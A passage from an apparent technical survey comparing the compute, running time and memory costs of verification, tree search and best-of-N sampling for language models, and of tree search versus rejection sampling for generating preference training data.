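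Counting correct solutions may make search look more productive than it is. Solutions from the same tree share text, and the search can continue past a finished answer by prompting the model to think again, which produces another solution that builds on the first. The budget-guided search also reached an answer on fewer problems than some of the simpler methods, so its correct solutions came from a narrower set of prompts.

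### Written checks can cost more than solutions

A verifier can write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and a developer can average several verdicts on the same solution. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, asked whether this is a better use of compute than drawing more solutions and voting. One model did both jobs, with fine-tuning for verification in some experiments. They measured cost in units of one solution:

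$$C = S(1+\lambda V)$$

Here S is the number of solutions, V is the number of checks on each, and λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. The fine-tuned verifiers had λ = 2, so a solution with 32 checks takes 65 units of compute, and verification is more than 98% of the total. Singhi and colleagues took λ from the token limits (2,048 for a check and 1,024 for a solution), not from the actual lengths of the texts. The formula also excludes the text that the verifier reads. If every check has to reread its solution, a check with λ = 2 takes about 50% more compute.

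When methods were compared by number of solutions, as in earlier papers, Llama-3.1-8B with 32 checks matched self-consistency with a quarter as many solutions. Including the compute used for the checks reversed the result. The table shows how much compute verification needed, relative to self-consistency, to match self-consistency's best accuracy and to exceed it by the amount in the last column.

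| Model and test | Compute to match | Compute for the gain | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned verifier, MATH | 8 times | 128 times | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned verifier, MATH | 64 times | 512 times | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned verifier, AIME 2024 | 16 times | 256 times | nearly double |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted verifier, MATH | 4 times | 64 times | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted verifier, GPQA Diamond | not stated | 256 times | 2.5% |
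| QwQ-32B, prompted verifier, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 16 times | 2.5% |

The tests used 128 MATH problems and 64 GPQA questions, so some gains amount to only two or three questions. The multiples are large because verification was better only at budgets where sampling more solutions no longer improved self-consistency. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, self-consistency levelled off at about 128 solutions, or 128 units, while the largest verification experiment used 256 solutions with 32 checks each, or 16,640 units.

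Difficulty also mattered here, with verification improving accuracy by up to 30% relative to self-consistency on the hardest MATH problems. A verifier can pick out a correct answer that appears only once, which a vote would miss. The fine-tuned verifier needed up to 16 times less compute than a prompted one to reach the same accuracy, not counting the compute used for fine-tuning or for GPT-4o to write the training examples.

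Singhi and colleagues also worked out how to divide a budget that is large enough for verification. In their fits for Llama-3.1-8B, the best number of solutions grows with compute C as C^0.57, and the best number of checks per solution grows as C^0.39. With ten times the compute, the best split has about 3.7 times as many solutions and about 2.5 times as many checks per solution.

Voting can't be used for most preference prompts, so the choice is between a verifier that writes out its checks and an ordinary reward model that only reads the response. Reading a response once with a model of the same size takes roughly 1 unit of compute, while 32 written checks take 64. The self-consistency results do not show whether written checks would be worth the extra compute for these prompts.

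### Tree search on helpful and harmless responses

*TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to alignment data. It uses models based on Llama 3 8B to compare tree search with best-of-128 on general instructions, conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and questions about textbooks. With responses limited to 192 tokens, TreeBoN generates 128 openings of 48 tokens, keeps the best 32, generates four continuations of each, and repeats this until it has 128 full-length responses. A reward model then selects the final response. Both methods generate 24,576 tokens.

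Ordinary reward models learn from complete responses and can be erratic on partial ones. In one example, the score of a response explaining variance fell by 6.13 when it reached the words "you can use the following formula", then rose by 4.12 two sentences later, when it began to define the symbols. A search that pruned the response when its score fell would have discarded a sensible explanation because it introduced a formula.

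Qiu and colleagues therefore scored partial responses with a DPO-trained model. The score was the gain from the DPO loss, with the generator as the reference model and more weight on early tokens. They tried two such models and had GPT-4 compare TreeBoN's response with the best-of-128 response. The table shows TreeBoN's win rate, averaged over four datasets.

| Maximum length in tokens | 192 | 384 | 576 | 768 |
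|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from Salesforce's SFR model | 63.1% | 62.6% | 59.4% | 56.6% |
| Scores from the RLHFlow model | 62.3% | 56.6% | 52.5% | 49.6% |

Each dataset contributed 100 prompts, with three runs on each. The standard error for a single dataset would be just under three percentage points if the runs were independent, but it is probably higher because they repeat the same prompts. TreeBoN's advantage at 192 tokens is too large and consistent to be due to chance. It shrinks as responses get longer, and with the RLHFlow model it disappears by 768 tokens. The short token limits also cut off many responses mid-sentence, so GPT-4 often judged text that nobody would use as a training example.

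Switching to the DPO score might have been enough to produce these results without tree search. Qiu and colleagues tested this on AlpacaFarm, the set of general instructions, using the RLHFlow model. The table again gives win rates against best-of-128 with the ordinary reward model.

| Method | 192 | 384 | 576 | 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search with the ordinary reward model | 50.5% | 51.7% | 51.3% | 53.0% |
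| Best-of-128 with the DPO score | 64.9% | 51.3% | 43.1% | 39.3% |
| Best-of-128 with the weighted DPO score | 58.5% | 52.2% | 57.5% | 53.2% |
| TreeBoN | 63.6% | 62.2% | 58.2% | 51.3% |

With the ordinary reward model, the tree made almost no difference. At 192 tokens, best-of-128 with the DPO score did as well as TreeBoN, so the better scores could account for the whole gain. The tree clearly helped only at 384 tokens, where TreeBoN's win rate was ten points higher than that of either version of best-of-128 with a DPO score. With the SFR model, TreeBoN beat the better of the two best-of-128 versions at every length, but only by two to six points.

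Qiu and colleagues counted only part of the compute used for scoring. They doubled the generation FLOPs of both methods to cover the reward model in best-of-N and the DPO-trained model in TreeBoN, but they left out the reward model that TreeBoN also runs at the end. If every model reuses its stored results, this extra pass makes TreeBoN use at most 9% more FLOPs than best-of-N, because the final responses share their openings. If the scoring models reprocess everything, TreeBoN uses 75% more FLOPs than best-of-N, ignoring the prompt.

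TreeBoN also won 54.5% of comparisons with best-of-128 when it had only eight responses' worth of tokens, or 6% of the compute. This is weak evidence that TreeBoN is much more efficient, because with the same number of tokens it won only 56.4% of comparisons with best-of-8. Best-of-128 was therefore hardly a stronger opponent than best-of-8 in GPT-4's judgement. The extra 120 samples probably helped so little because the reward model was a weak guide to what GPT-4 preferred.

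A developer with a good DPO-trained model can sample from it directly instead of using it to guide a weaker generator. The win-rate experiments do not show which works better, because they compared TreeBoN with beam search on such a model but not with best-of-N on one.

Qiu and colleagues also used a dedicated process reward model on GSM8K. With 128 candidates and a limit of 192 tokens, tree search raised accuracy from 43.7% to 51.0% for the RLHFlow model. At 384 tokens, which is enough to finish most solutions, best-of-N scored 97.3% and tree search 95.7%, a difference within the error. Much of the gain at 192 tokens may have come from finding solutions short enough to finish, and a higher limit would also have let more solutions finish.

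### Checking answers with web searches

When an agent answers questions by searching the web, each search by the agent or its verifier may add to the cost. At the prices in *FINEVERIFY* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one search costs one cent, as much as 5,000 output tokens from GPT-5-mini. Counting only tokens could therefore miss much of the cost.

FineVerify splits a question into conditions that a correct answer must meet, such as when an author was born and which prize they won. For each proposed answer, the model looks for evidence on every condition, and the score is the share of conditions that the evidence supports. The process stops if an answer meets every condition. Otherwise, it makes up to four attempts and returns the highest-scoring answer. It reuses earlier checks if the same answer comes up again.

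Zhao and colleagues tested it on 564 questions from four benchmarks. These are the averages for GPT-5-mini:

| Method | Accuracy | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 59.2% | $0.11 |
| Majority vote of four | 60.1% | $0.41 |
| Most confident of four | 65.8% | $0.41 |
| One final answer written from all four | 66.3% | $0.48 |
| One overall check of each answer | 64.7% | $0.59 |
| FineVerify | 67.4% | $0.45 |

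Majority voting was the hardest baseline to beat in the mathematics audits, but it barely helped here. Correct answers are rare on these questions and wrong ones vary, so the most common answer is often wrong. Even asking GPT-5-mini how confident it was in each attempt worked much better. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of obscure facts, FineVerify's accuracy rose from 49.5% with one attempt to 70.0% with 16. Voting's accuracy stayed nearly flat over the same range, so using the same compute for more attempts would not have helped it.

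The advantage over the other selection methods is much less certain. FineVerify beat choosing the most confident attempt by 1.6 points, or about nine questions, and cost 10% more. Zhao and colleagues had used FineVerify to find and correct ten errors in the BrowseComp-Plus questions. On 150 questions that they left uncorrected, FineVerify scored 64.0%, choosing the most confident attempt scored 62.7%, and an overall check scored 63.3%.

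Stopping early makes it hard to separate the verifier's share of the cost. On one benchmark, FineVerify cost 24 cents per question, while four attempts with no verification cost 28 cents. For the overall check, which always made four attempts, verification added 18 cents to a base cost of 41 cents, making it about 30% of the total. The dollar figures exclude the cost of the graphics processor that Zhao and colleagues used to search BrowseComp-Plus's local collection of documents.

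FineVerify checks complete answers, so it is a form of reranking rather than tree search. It works because checking a proposed answer is often easier than finding one, and because the searches give the verifier evidence it would otherwise lack. The same approach could suit alignment data with several explicit requirements if each is easy to check.

### What the comparisons counted

| Study | Cost held equal | Verifier's work | Test items |
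|---|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues | Number of responses | Left out, along with the estimate of difficulty | 500 |
| Wu and colleagues | Generator FLOPs | Left out | 500 from MATH, plus the GSM8K test set |
| Singhi and colleagues | FLOPs for written tokens | Included, up to 98% of the total | 128 from MATH, 64 from GPQA, plus AIME |
| Qiu and colleagues | Output tokens and FLOPs | Half the FLOPs, without TreeBoN's final pass | 100 per dataset |
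| Miyamoto and colleagues | Generator's output tokens | Left out | 134 from MATH-500, 60 from AIME, 120 in physics |
| Zhao and colleagues | Up to four attempts, with dollar costs reported | Included in the dollar costs | 564 |

Tree search is most likely to beat independent sampling at equal compute when partial scores are accurate, scoring uses little compute compared with generating text, and the problem is hard but still solvable for the model. Partial scores are rarely accurate on ordinary chat prompts, because a standard reward model is unreliable on half-written responses. For such prompts, improving the scorer and using it for best-of-N is the safer first step.

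## Measurements of running time and memory

Two methods can use the same number of FLOPs and still take very different amounts of time. A FLOP count covers only arithmetic, but when a language model generates text, the processor usually spends more time fetching numbers from memory than calculating with them.

### Why writing is slower than reading

A model writes a response one token at a time, and for every token the processor must fetch all the model's parameters from memory. At two bytes each, 8 billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes. Suppose a chip reads 3.2 terabytes per second and performs 800 trillion FLOPs per second, which are round figures slightly below those of an Nvidia H100. It would fetch the parameters in 5 milliseconds and do the arithmetic for one token in 0.02 milliseconds.

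If the chip generates eight responses in parallel, it loads the weights once for all eight. A step still takes about 5 milliseconds but produces eight tokens instead of one. The arithmetic takes as long as loading the weights only when about 250 responses run in parallel. Successive rewrites can't share a load, because each one needs the finished text of the previous one.

Verma (2026) measured this effect in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, using Qwen3-8B on one H100 with responses of up to 256 tokens. The costs assume a rental price of $4 per hour.

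| Responses written at once | Tokens per second | Latency | GPU cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 139.6 | 1.83 s | $7.96 |
| 8 | 947 | 1.92 s | $1.17 |
| 32 | 3,377 | 2.13 s | $0.33 |
| 128 | 10,230 | 2.82 s | $0.11 |
| Continuous batching | 17,686 | 6.54 s | $0.06 |

Writing 128 responses took only 54% longer than writing one. In the last row, the program starts a new response as soon as another finishes, so the batch stays full. At these speeds, a developer working on one prompt at a time would wait 3.4 seconds for best-of-8 in the worked example, which outputs 3,200 tokens, and 15.8 seconds for refinement, which outputs 2,200.

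Reading is much faster than writing because the model can process a whole text at once, with a single load of the weights. On the chip above, a reward model with 8 billion parameters could read a 500-token response in about 10 milliseconds, while a generator of the same size would need 2 seconds to write 400 tokens without batching. The two jobs require similar numbers of FLOPs, so a FLOP count overstates the time that an ordinary reward model adds. A verifier that writes out its checks, like the one Singhi and colleagues tested, loses this speed advantage.

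The processor also has to fetch the KV cache, the stored results for the text so far. Verma gives its approximate size per token as

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{KV heads} \times \text{head size} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

where the KV heads are the parts of each layer whose results the cache holds. A model with 32 layers and 8 such heads of size 128 stores about 0.13 megabytes per token. A 500-token response then needs 66 megabytes, which is negligible beside 16 gigabytes of weights. At 30,000 tokens, it needs 3.9 gigabytes, so four such responses require as much reading per step as the weights do.

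### Tree searches with equal FLOPs and unequal times

Branches that begin with the same tokens can share the cache entries for those tokens. Suppose a search has 16 partial responses of 400 tokens each. If their first 300 tokens are the same, the cache holds 300 + 16 × 100 = 1,900 tokens, not counting the prompt, compared with 6,400 if they have no shared beginning.

In *ETS*, Hooper, Kim and colleagues (2025) timed three tree searches that differ in how much their branches share. They used 100 MATH-500 problems, eight at a time, with a 34-billion-parameter Llemma generator on one H100 and a process reward model of the same size on another. Each search had a width of 256 continuations per step. Beam search kept the best 16 partial solutions. DVTS (diverse verifier tree search) split the tree into 16 subtrees and ran a beam search in each. REBASE divided the continuations among the partial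 solutions according to their scores.

The three searches made similar numbers of model calls and used similar numbers of FLOPs, estimated from the tokens they generated. But REBASE took much longer because it kept more varied partial solutions, which needed a larger cache. A larger cache takes longer to read. If it doesn't fit in memory, the program has to process the branches in several groups and reload the weights for each group. It may also have to delete stored results for earlier steps and recompute them.

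The advantage that Wu and colleagues reported for REBASE at equal FLOPs may therefore shrink when methods are compared by running time. Hooper and colleagues did not time independent sampling, so their profiling doesn't show whether REBASE would still beat it. Independent responses share only the prompt, so they need an even larger cache, but generating them doesn't require pausing for scores at every step.

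The method that Hooper and colleagues propose, ETS, keeps some of REBASE's variety but discards branches that repeat each other. At each step, it chooses the set S of partial solutions that maximises

$$w(S)-\lambda_b\,v(S)+\lambda_d\,c(S)$$

Here w(S) is the share of continuations that REBASE would give to the solutions in S, so the first term rewards keeping high-scoring solutions. The second term penalises v(S), the share of the tree's steps that must stay in memory. For the third term, the program groups steps with similar meanings into clusters, and c(S) is the share of clusters that S covers. The constants λ_b and λ_d weight the last two terms. Two first steps that both divide distance by time would fall in the same cluster, so the search can drop one of them without lowering c(S).

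At width 256, ETS needed a cache 1.8 times smaller than REBASE's and had 1.4 times the throughput, with an accuracy of 52.8% against 52.0% for REBASE. Hooper and colleagues chose λ_b as the largest value that lowered accuracy by no more than 0.2 points, so the nearly equal accuracy is partly a result of tuning. The cache saving also depends on a wide search, since at width 16 ETS reduced the cache by a factor of only 1.2 on the same problems.

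### Writing a shared beginning once

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) noticed in *TreePO* that when a model answers the same mathematics problem 16 times, many of the solutions begin with nearly the same reasoning. Their method writes responses in segments and branches after each segment, so several responses can share a beginning that the model writes only once. It needs no reward model to choose branches, and it stops a branch that starts repeating itself. They designed it for reinforcement learning, where the responses a model writes for its own training are also called rollouts.

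The paper measures the tree method's speed on H100s with three 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, using batches of 64 prompts with 64 responses each and up to 7,000 tokens per response. On average, the tree method finished 40% more responses per second than independent sampling. This reduces the time per response by 29%, not the 40% stated in the paper's introduction.

The gain in throughput depended on how similar the responses were. Throughput reached about twice that of independent sampling for the two instruction-tuned models. For the mathematics model without instruction tuning, it peaked at about 16 responses per prompt and then fell as the responses diverged.

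Sharing can also reduce accuracy. Li, Gu and colleagues compared tree sampling with independent sampling on five mathematics benchmarks, taking a majority vote over 16 responses. These are the results for the more accurate of their two trained models:

| Sampling method | Accuracy | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 58.2% | 6.40 |
| Tree, two branches per split | 54.7% | 3.65 |
| Tree, four branches per split | 57.3% | 4.56 |
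| Tree, eight branches per split | 58.1% | 5.05 |

The last setting saved about a fifth of the time with almost no loss of accuracy. The fastest setting lost 3.5 points, and a developer could have drawn about nine independent responses in the same time. The comparison does not include a vote over those nine responses, which might well have been more accurate than the fastest setting, since the last few votes usually add little.

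Training can also take less time if a beginning shared by several responses is processed only once. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that this made training on agent trajectories up to 40 times faster, with mathematically equivalent results. If *k* responses share their first *a* tokens and then continue separately for *b* tokens each, the number of tokens to process falls from *k*(*a* + *b*) to *a* + *kb*. A preference pair has *k* = 2, so the reduction can't exceed a factor of two. A reduction near a factor of 40 requires at least 40 responses that share almost all their tokens.

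### One long response or many short ones

*Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest example of a conflict between token counts and running time. Using the reasoning model s1.1-32B on MATH-500 problems, it compares lengthening the reasoning in a single response with taking a majority vote over parallel responses of fixed length.

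The single long response and the vote both reached 83.3% accuracy. The single response needed about 2,500 tokens (2^11.3) and the vote about 21,600 (2^14.4), or 8.6 times as many. But the single response took 1.6 times as long, so which method is more efficient depends on whether the comparison uses tokens or running time.

The model's size explains most of the difference. Its weights take up about 64 gigabytes, while the cache for a 1,024-token response takes up a quarter of a gigabyte, so adding a parallel response hardly slows down each step. Going from 1 to 16 responses raised accuracy by nearly ten points in almost the same time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that the single response had one sixteenth of the vote's throughput. Since it used 8.6 times fewer tokens, it would then take 1.9 times as long as the vote rather than 1.6, but throughput also varies with text length.

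Search and refinement also have to wait between steps. Huang and colleagues timed beam search, best-of-N and majority voting on one question at a time. Beam search was the most accurate and took by far the longest. Refinement can be faster than voting if it stops early. In *CoRefine* (2026), a small controller decides after each round whether to continue, and the model averaged 2.7 rounds. On AIME 2024, this method took 10.38 hours and reached 90.0% accuracy, while a vote over 20 responses took 11.85 hours and reached 90.6%. A version that also branched took 4.65 hours and matched the vote's accuracy.

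### When many prompts fill the hardware

All these waiting times are latencies, the time taken to finish one prompt. Someone making a dataset cares more about throughput, the amount of work the machine finishes per hour. *BatchGen* (Xu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) includes synthetic data generation among the jobs for which only the completion time of the whole batch matters. While one prompt waits for a critique or a score, the machine can work on others.

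This reverses the earlier result for refinement, which goes from almost five times slower than best-of-8 to about a third faster. At the highest speed that Verma measured, 17,686 tokens per second, refinement would need 0.12 seconds of machine time per prompt for its output, and best-of-8 would need 0.18. These figures exclude the 3,700 input tokens that refinement reads without a cache and the 4,000 that the reward model reads in best-of-8, but those are similar amounts of work.

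An experiment by Xu and colleagues shows how the cost of working in sequence can disappear. They ran recursive self-aggregation, a form of refinement in which the model reads several of its earlier answers and writes new ones. DeepSeek-R1 wrote answers of 8,000 tokens on 16 H20 processors. One version used four rounds of eight answers and another used two rounds of sixteen, so both wrote 32 answers per question. With BatchGen, the system that Xu and colleagues built for offline jobs, these are the numbers of questions finished before each deadline:

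| Version | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Four rounds of eight answers | 16 | 43 |
| Two rounds of sixteen answers | 21 | 42 |

Under the short deadline, the system had to use smaller batches, and the extra rounds reduced the output. With an hour available, the extra rounds made no difference to the output, even though the four-round version also read more text.

The advantage of voting in the experiment by Wang, Zhang and colleagues would disappear in the same way. They acknowledge that on servers handling hundreds or thousands of requests, arithmetic becomes the main limit and tokens are a reasonable measure of the budget. The single long response would then use far less of the budget than voting. Speculative decoding, which they also tested, would lose its advantage too. In this technique, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. It made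 QwQ-32B up to 1.64 times faster by using idle arithmetic capacity, but a full batch leaves little of that capacity free.

The savings from ETS and TreePO are more likely to carry over because both experiments already ran many responses at once. A smaller cache lets more prompts fit in memory, which matters most when the machine is busy.

Timings are comparable only if the methods use equally efficient software. Verma ran the same model and prompts on the same H100 with three setups. A standard Hugging Face program processing one prompt at a time produced 24 tokens per second, the same program with batches of 32 produced 654, and the serving program vLLM produced 13,393. That difference is far larger than any between the methods in this section, so a search in a research codebase could easily look slow beside best-of-N in vLLM.

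### Long responses limit the batch

A developer can't always keep hundreds of responses in memory. Verma found that one H100 running Qwen3-14B had room for 245,088 tokens of cache. That is enough for 119 responses of 2,048 tokens, but only seven of 32,768. With only seven responses at once, repeatedly fetching the weights takes up much of the time, even if thousands of prompts are waiting.

In tests of older models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, *SLIM* (2026) shows that throughput rises almost in proportion to batch size at first, then levels off well before memory is full. After that point, a larger batch mainly makes each response slower.

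Long responses also require more cache reading per token. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, give the total amount read for N responses to one prompt as

$$C_{\text{mem}} = 2L_{\text{in}}L_{\text{out}}D + N L_{\text{out}}^2 D$$

L_in is the length of the prompt, L_out the length of each response, and D the number of values stored per token, at two bytes each. The first term doesn't contain N because all the responses can share the prompt's cache. The formula omits the weights, which add little per response in a large batch. Four responses of 8,000 tokens contain as many tokens as eight of 4,000, but they make the second term twice as large.

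Even with the squared term, if each of the vote's responses in the earlier comparison had 1,024 tokens, the vote would read about 3.5 times as much cache as the single response of 2,500 tokens. The squared term matters more for reasoning traces of tens of thousands of tokens, for which FLOPs and output tokens both understate how much cache reads grow with length.

The cache also makes small models less efficient than their size suggests. Qwen3-0.6B has 1.2 gigabytes of weights but needs 3.5 gigabytes of cache for 32,000 tokens. Qwen3-32B has about 50 times as many parameters but needs only 8 gigabytes of cache. Sadhukhan and colleagues converted memory reads into equivalent FLOPs, using the specifications of Nvidia's B200, and compared how many AIME problems each Qwen3 model solved in at least one of its attempts. Drawing many samples from small models was the most efficient choice when they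 counted only FLOPs, but drawing fewer samples from the 14-billion-parameter model was better when they included memory. These figures were calculated, not measured, but they show that the choice of generator can depend on whether memory is counted.

### Waiting for the last response

Even in a large batch, eventually only a few slow responses are still being generated. In a production workload that Xu and colleagues examined, DeepSeek-R1's longest response was 9.2 times the 95th-percentile length. They estimate that existing systems lose between 10% and 70% of their achievable performance because of such imbalances.

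When someone makes a fixed dataset, this loss occurs mainly at the end, because new prompts can replace finished ones until none are left. In synchronous reinforcement learning, it recurs at every step, since the model can't be updated until all its responses are complete. In *TIDE*, Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the loss on mathematics problems and on a task in which the model writes and runs database queries over several turns. On eight H200s, 99% of the database responses finished within 36 seconds, but the last took 157 seconds. Across their tests, idle processors wasted up to 30.0% of GPU time and shrinking batches up to another 9.8%. The systems achieved 57% to 83% of the best possible throughput.

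The loss can be larger with longer responses. *BubbleSpec* (2026) reports that in some long-context training, idle gaps exceed 60% of the time spent generating responses. Xu and colleagues describe a run with 256 responses per step on 16 processors, in which the last eight or fewer responses took 30% to 80% of the generation time. TIDE recovers some of the lost time by starting to train on finished responses while others are still being generated, and was up to 1.36 times faster than the usual arrangement. A method that alternates between generating preference data and training on it has a similar wait in every round, which a FLOP count would not include.

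### Agents that lose their cache

Agents add another problem because they stop generating while they wait for a tool, such as a web search or a program. The cache has to hold their growing text during each pause. If memory runs short, the serving program usually deletes the least recently used cached results, which often belong to the waiting agents. When a tool returns its answer, the model then has to process that agent's whole history again.

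*CONCUR* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied this in offline jobs. The paper counts generating training data from a stronger model as one such job. In a run with DeepSeek-V3, about 90% of the text the program needed was in the cache at first. That share then fell sharply and stayed low for most of the run, although the memory was nearly full throughout. Repeated reading took 49.1% of total time, and adding more agents lowered throughput.

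Their remedy is to run fewer agents at once. A controller adds agents gradually while the cache is working well and cuts the number sharply when it is not. This raised throughput by up to 4.09 times with Qwen3-32B and 1.90 times with DeepSeek-V3, without changing either model.

Other measurements show a problem of similar size. In *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), the share of text found in the cache fell from about 98% to between 16% and 26% when memory ran out, and generation slowed by up to 66%. *ThunderAgent* (2026) reports that requests took up to 7.14 times as long on two machines with eight H100s each.

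Refinement loops and tree searches could also lose their cached text if they pause for a slow judge or a set of tests while other prompts fill the memory. In the worked example, rereading the whole history every time raised refinement's compute from 37 trillion FLOPs to 152 trillion. On a crowded machine, the second figure may be closer to the compute actually used, so a paper that assumes full reuse should also report how often the program found the text in its cache.

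## Training experiments on tree search against rejection sampling

A method that finds better responses does not necessarily produce better training data, so researchers have to test this by training a model on the responses. Tree search could help in three ways. It might yield more usable examples for the same number of tokens. It can supply pairs of responses that share a beginning. It might also change the mix of data by covering harder problems or pairing responses that are closer in quality. Most experiments change several of these factors at once.

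### Pairs matched by score

Kim and colleagues made a careful early comparison in December 2024. They generated about 48,000 prompts, each with four to six of their checkable constraints. One prompt asks for a graduation speech with capitalised vowels, seven bold words, exactly three exclamation marks, a sixth sentence that starts with "today" and a one-line summary. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 64 responses per prompt for rejection sampling. For MCTS, the same model generated a tree up to five levels deep, with four continuations at each expanded point and four rollouts from each continuation. Kim and colleagues then trained the model on the resulting pairs with DPO.

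A program counted how many constraints each response met, so the researchers could draw pairs with identical scores from both sources. They also matched the number of pairs and the number of different prompts. The main remaining difference between the datasets is the shared beginning, although text written during a search may also differ in other ways.

The table shows one result for each side, both from prompts with four constraints. Accuracy is the percentage of responses that meet every constraint. IFEval is a public test of instruction following, and Kim and colleagues wrote the other two tests.

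| Constraints met by chosen and rejected response | Source of pairs | IFEval | Four-constraint test | Six-constraint test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | Rejection sampling | 76.7 | 35.0 | 12.9 |
| 4 and 3 | MCTS | 79.6 | 39.1 | 15.0 |
| 3 and 0 | Rejection sampling | 80.1 | 39.3 | 14.4 |
| 3 and 0 | MCTS | 79.4 | 39.2 | 13.6 |
| No training | | 71.7 | 27.8 | 7.3 |

MCTS did better on IFEval in 19 of the 24 kinds of dataset compared, with an average lead of 0.5 points across all 24. On the four-constraint test it did better in 22, with an average lead of 1.6 points. Kim and colleagues doubted that such a small margin justifies the added complexity of MCTS in ordinary use, and the margin is also small compared with the variation between runs. Rejection sampling with scores of 3 and 0 appears in three of their comparisons and reached 80.1%, 79.0% and 79.7% on IFEval, presumably because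 the datasets differed in size.

The lead was larger when the two responses had similar scores. These are the average leads of MCTS for prompts with four or five constraints, with four datasets in each row:

| Difference in constraints met | IFEval | Four-constraint test |
|---|---|---|
| One | +1.5 | +3.2 |
| Two | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| Three | −0.1 | +0.9 |

This fits the earlier argument for shared beginnings, since siblings in a tree have fewer irrelevant differences than independent responses. When the rejected response breaks three more constraints than the chosen one, the difference in quality is easier to learn from even without a shared beginning. The pattern did not appear with six-constraint prompts, but Kim and colleagues did not test pairs that differed by only one constraint on those prompts.

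Close pairs were also the worst data from either source. Training on rejection-sampling pairs whose chosen response met three of four constraints gave an IFEval accuracy of 79.0% when the rejected response met none, 78.7% when it met one, and 74.6% when it met two. A developer whose verifier can measure the gap could therefore choose pairs with a wide one, or take the rejected response from a weaker generator. In the first table, wide pairs from plain sampling did about as well as close pairs from MCTS, slightly better on IFEval and the four-constraint test but slightly worse on the six-constraint test. Shared beginnings should help more when scores are too coarse or noisy to measure the gap. Kim and colleagues suggest something similar because MCTS gave steadier results across datasets, but they tested only constraints that a program can check.

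They also fine-tuned models on the chosen responses alone. Models trained on responses from rejection sampling scored 74.8% on IFEval for both four-constraint and five-constraint prompts, while those trained on responses from MCTS scored 73.3% and 73.9%. MCTS did slightly better on the four-constraint test. The search had not found clearly better examples to imitate, so its benefit under DPO probably came from the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses in each pair.

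### What the search may have cost

These comparisons equalised the datasets but not the compute used to make them. The stated settings allow a rough estimate. Suppose a response consists of five equal segments, one for each level of the tree. Expanding a point to level d means writing four new segments and sixteen rollouts to the end. In response-lengths, this costs

$$0.8 + 16\left(1-\frac{d}{5}\right)$$

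or 13.6 at the first level and 0.8 at the last. A search that expanded one point per level would write 36 response-lengths per prompt, compared with 64 for rejection sampling. The real figure is higher because Kim and colleagues ran several iterations at each level, though they don't give the number. Expanding every point in the tree would take 631 response-lengths. The settings are therefore compatible with anything from about half the cost of rejection sampling to ten times as much.

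These figures exclude self-evaluation. The generator also assessed each partial response in writing, listing the conditions on its content and judging whether the text met them so far. The search averaged several of these assessments, each of which could easily be as long as the segment it assessed. Kim and colleagues describe MCTS as slower and more compute-intensive, so the total was probably above 64 response-lengths.

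Rejection sampling may have used more compute than necessary. Increasing the number of responses per prompt from 4 to 64 improved the trained model only up to about 32. Half the samples therefore added very little, and the compute for them could have gone to new prompts. On the other hand, equal dataset sizes hide one advantage of MCTS, which produced more close pairs than the experiment could use.

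Earlier in 2024, Xie and colleagues compared their step-by-step pairs from MCTS with pairs of whole responses, and tried to make the compute comparable by adjusting the number of samples. Both methods used correctness checks and self-evaluation, and updated the generator between rounds. The starting model was a fine-tuned Mistral-7B.

| Test | Before preference training | Whole-response sampling | MCTS |
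|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.9% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| MATH | 28.9% | 32.9% | 32.2% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 60.6% | 75.3% | 76.4% |
| AI2Science, middle school | 70.9% | 87.3% | 88.2% |
| SciQ (science) | 80.8% | 87.6% | 88.5% |
| CommonSenseQA | 54.1% | 63.1% | 74.8% |

Five of the six differences are about one point. The sixth is on CommonSenseQA, where MCTS led by 11.7 points. But the model scored 79.3% on that test when trained to answer directly, without written reasoning or search. Xie and colleagues suggest that long reasoning can mislead the model when it lacks the relevant knowledge.

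Their best-known mathematics scores, 81.8% on GSM8K and 34.7% on MATH, come from a version that gave the search correct worked solutions. Those solutions raised the accuracy of the training labels from 81.2% to 97.9%, so the extra gain came more from better labels than from better search. Updating the generator between rounds also seems to have mattered more than the tree search. MCTS with a fixed generator reached only 70.8% on ARC-Challenge, 5.6 points below the updated version, although it also used less of the training data.

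### More correct solutions from the same tokens

Ordinary MCTS completes a response to score a step, then discards the completion, so much of the text it generates is wasted. *FastMCTS* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps every rollout in the tree. A correct rollout becomes a training example at once, and any of its steps can start a new branch.

The search also uses a modified rule for choosing where to branch. If nearly all attempts through a point have succeeded, or nearly all have failed, the search branches there instead of moving further down. On easy problems this is close to independent sampling, because most branches start near the top. The exploration bonus also shrinks where few attempts succeed, which steers the search towards branches that have worked.

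Li and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct solve 46,000 English mathematics problems and 50,000 from Chinese high schools, generating a similar number of tokens with each method. FastMCTS's settings give it 33 attempts, with three at the start and two in each of 15 further iterations.

| Per problem | English, rejection sampling | English, FastMCTS | Chinese, rejection sampling | Chinese, FastMCTS |
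|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens | 27,800 | 26,200 | 18,200 | 17,400 |
| Attempts | 30 | 33 | 24 | 33 |
| Correct solutions | 3.46 | 5.88 | 8.15 | 13.70 |
| Share of attempts correct | 11.5% | 17.8% | 34.0% | 41.5% |

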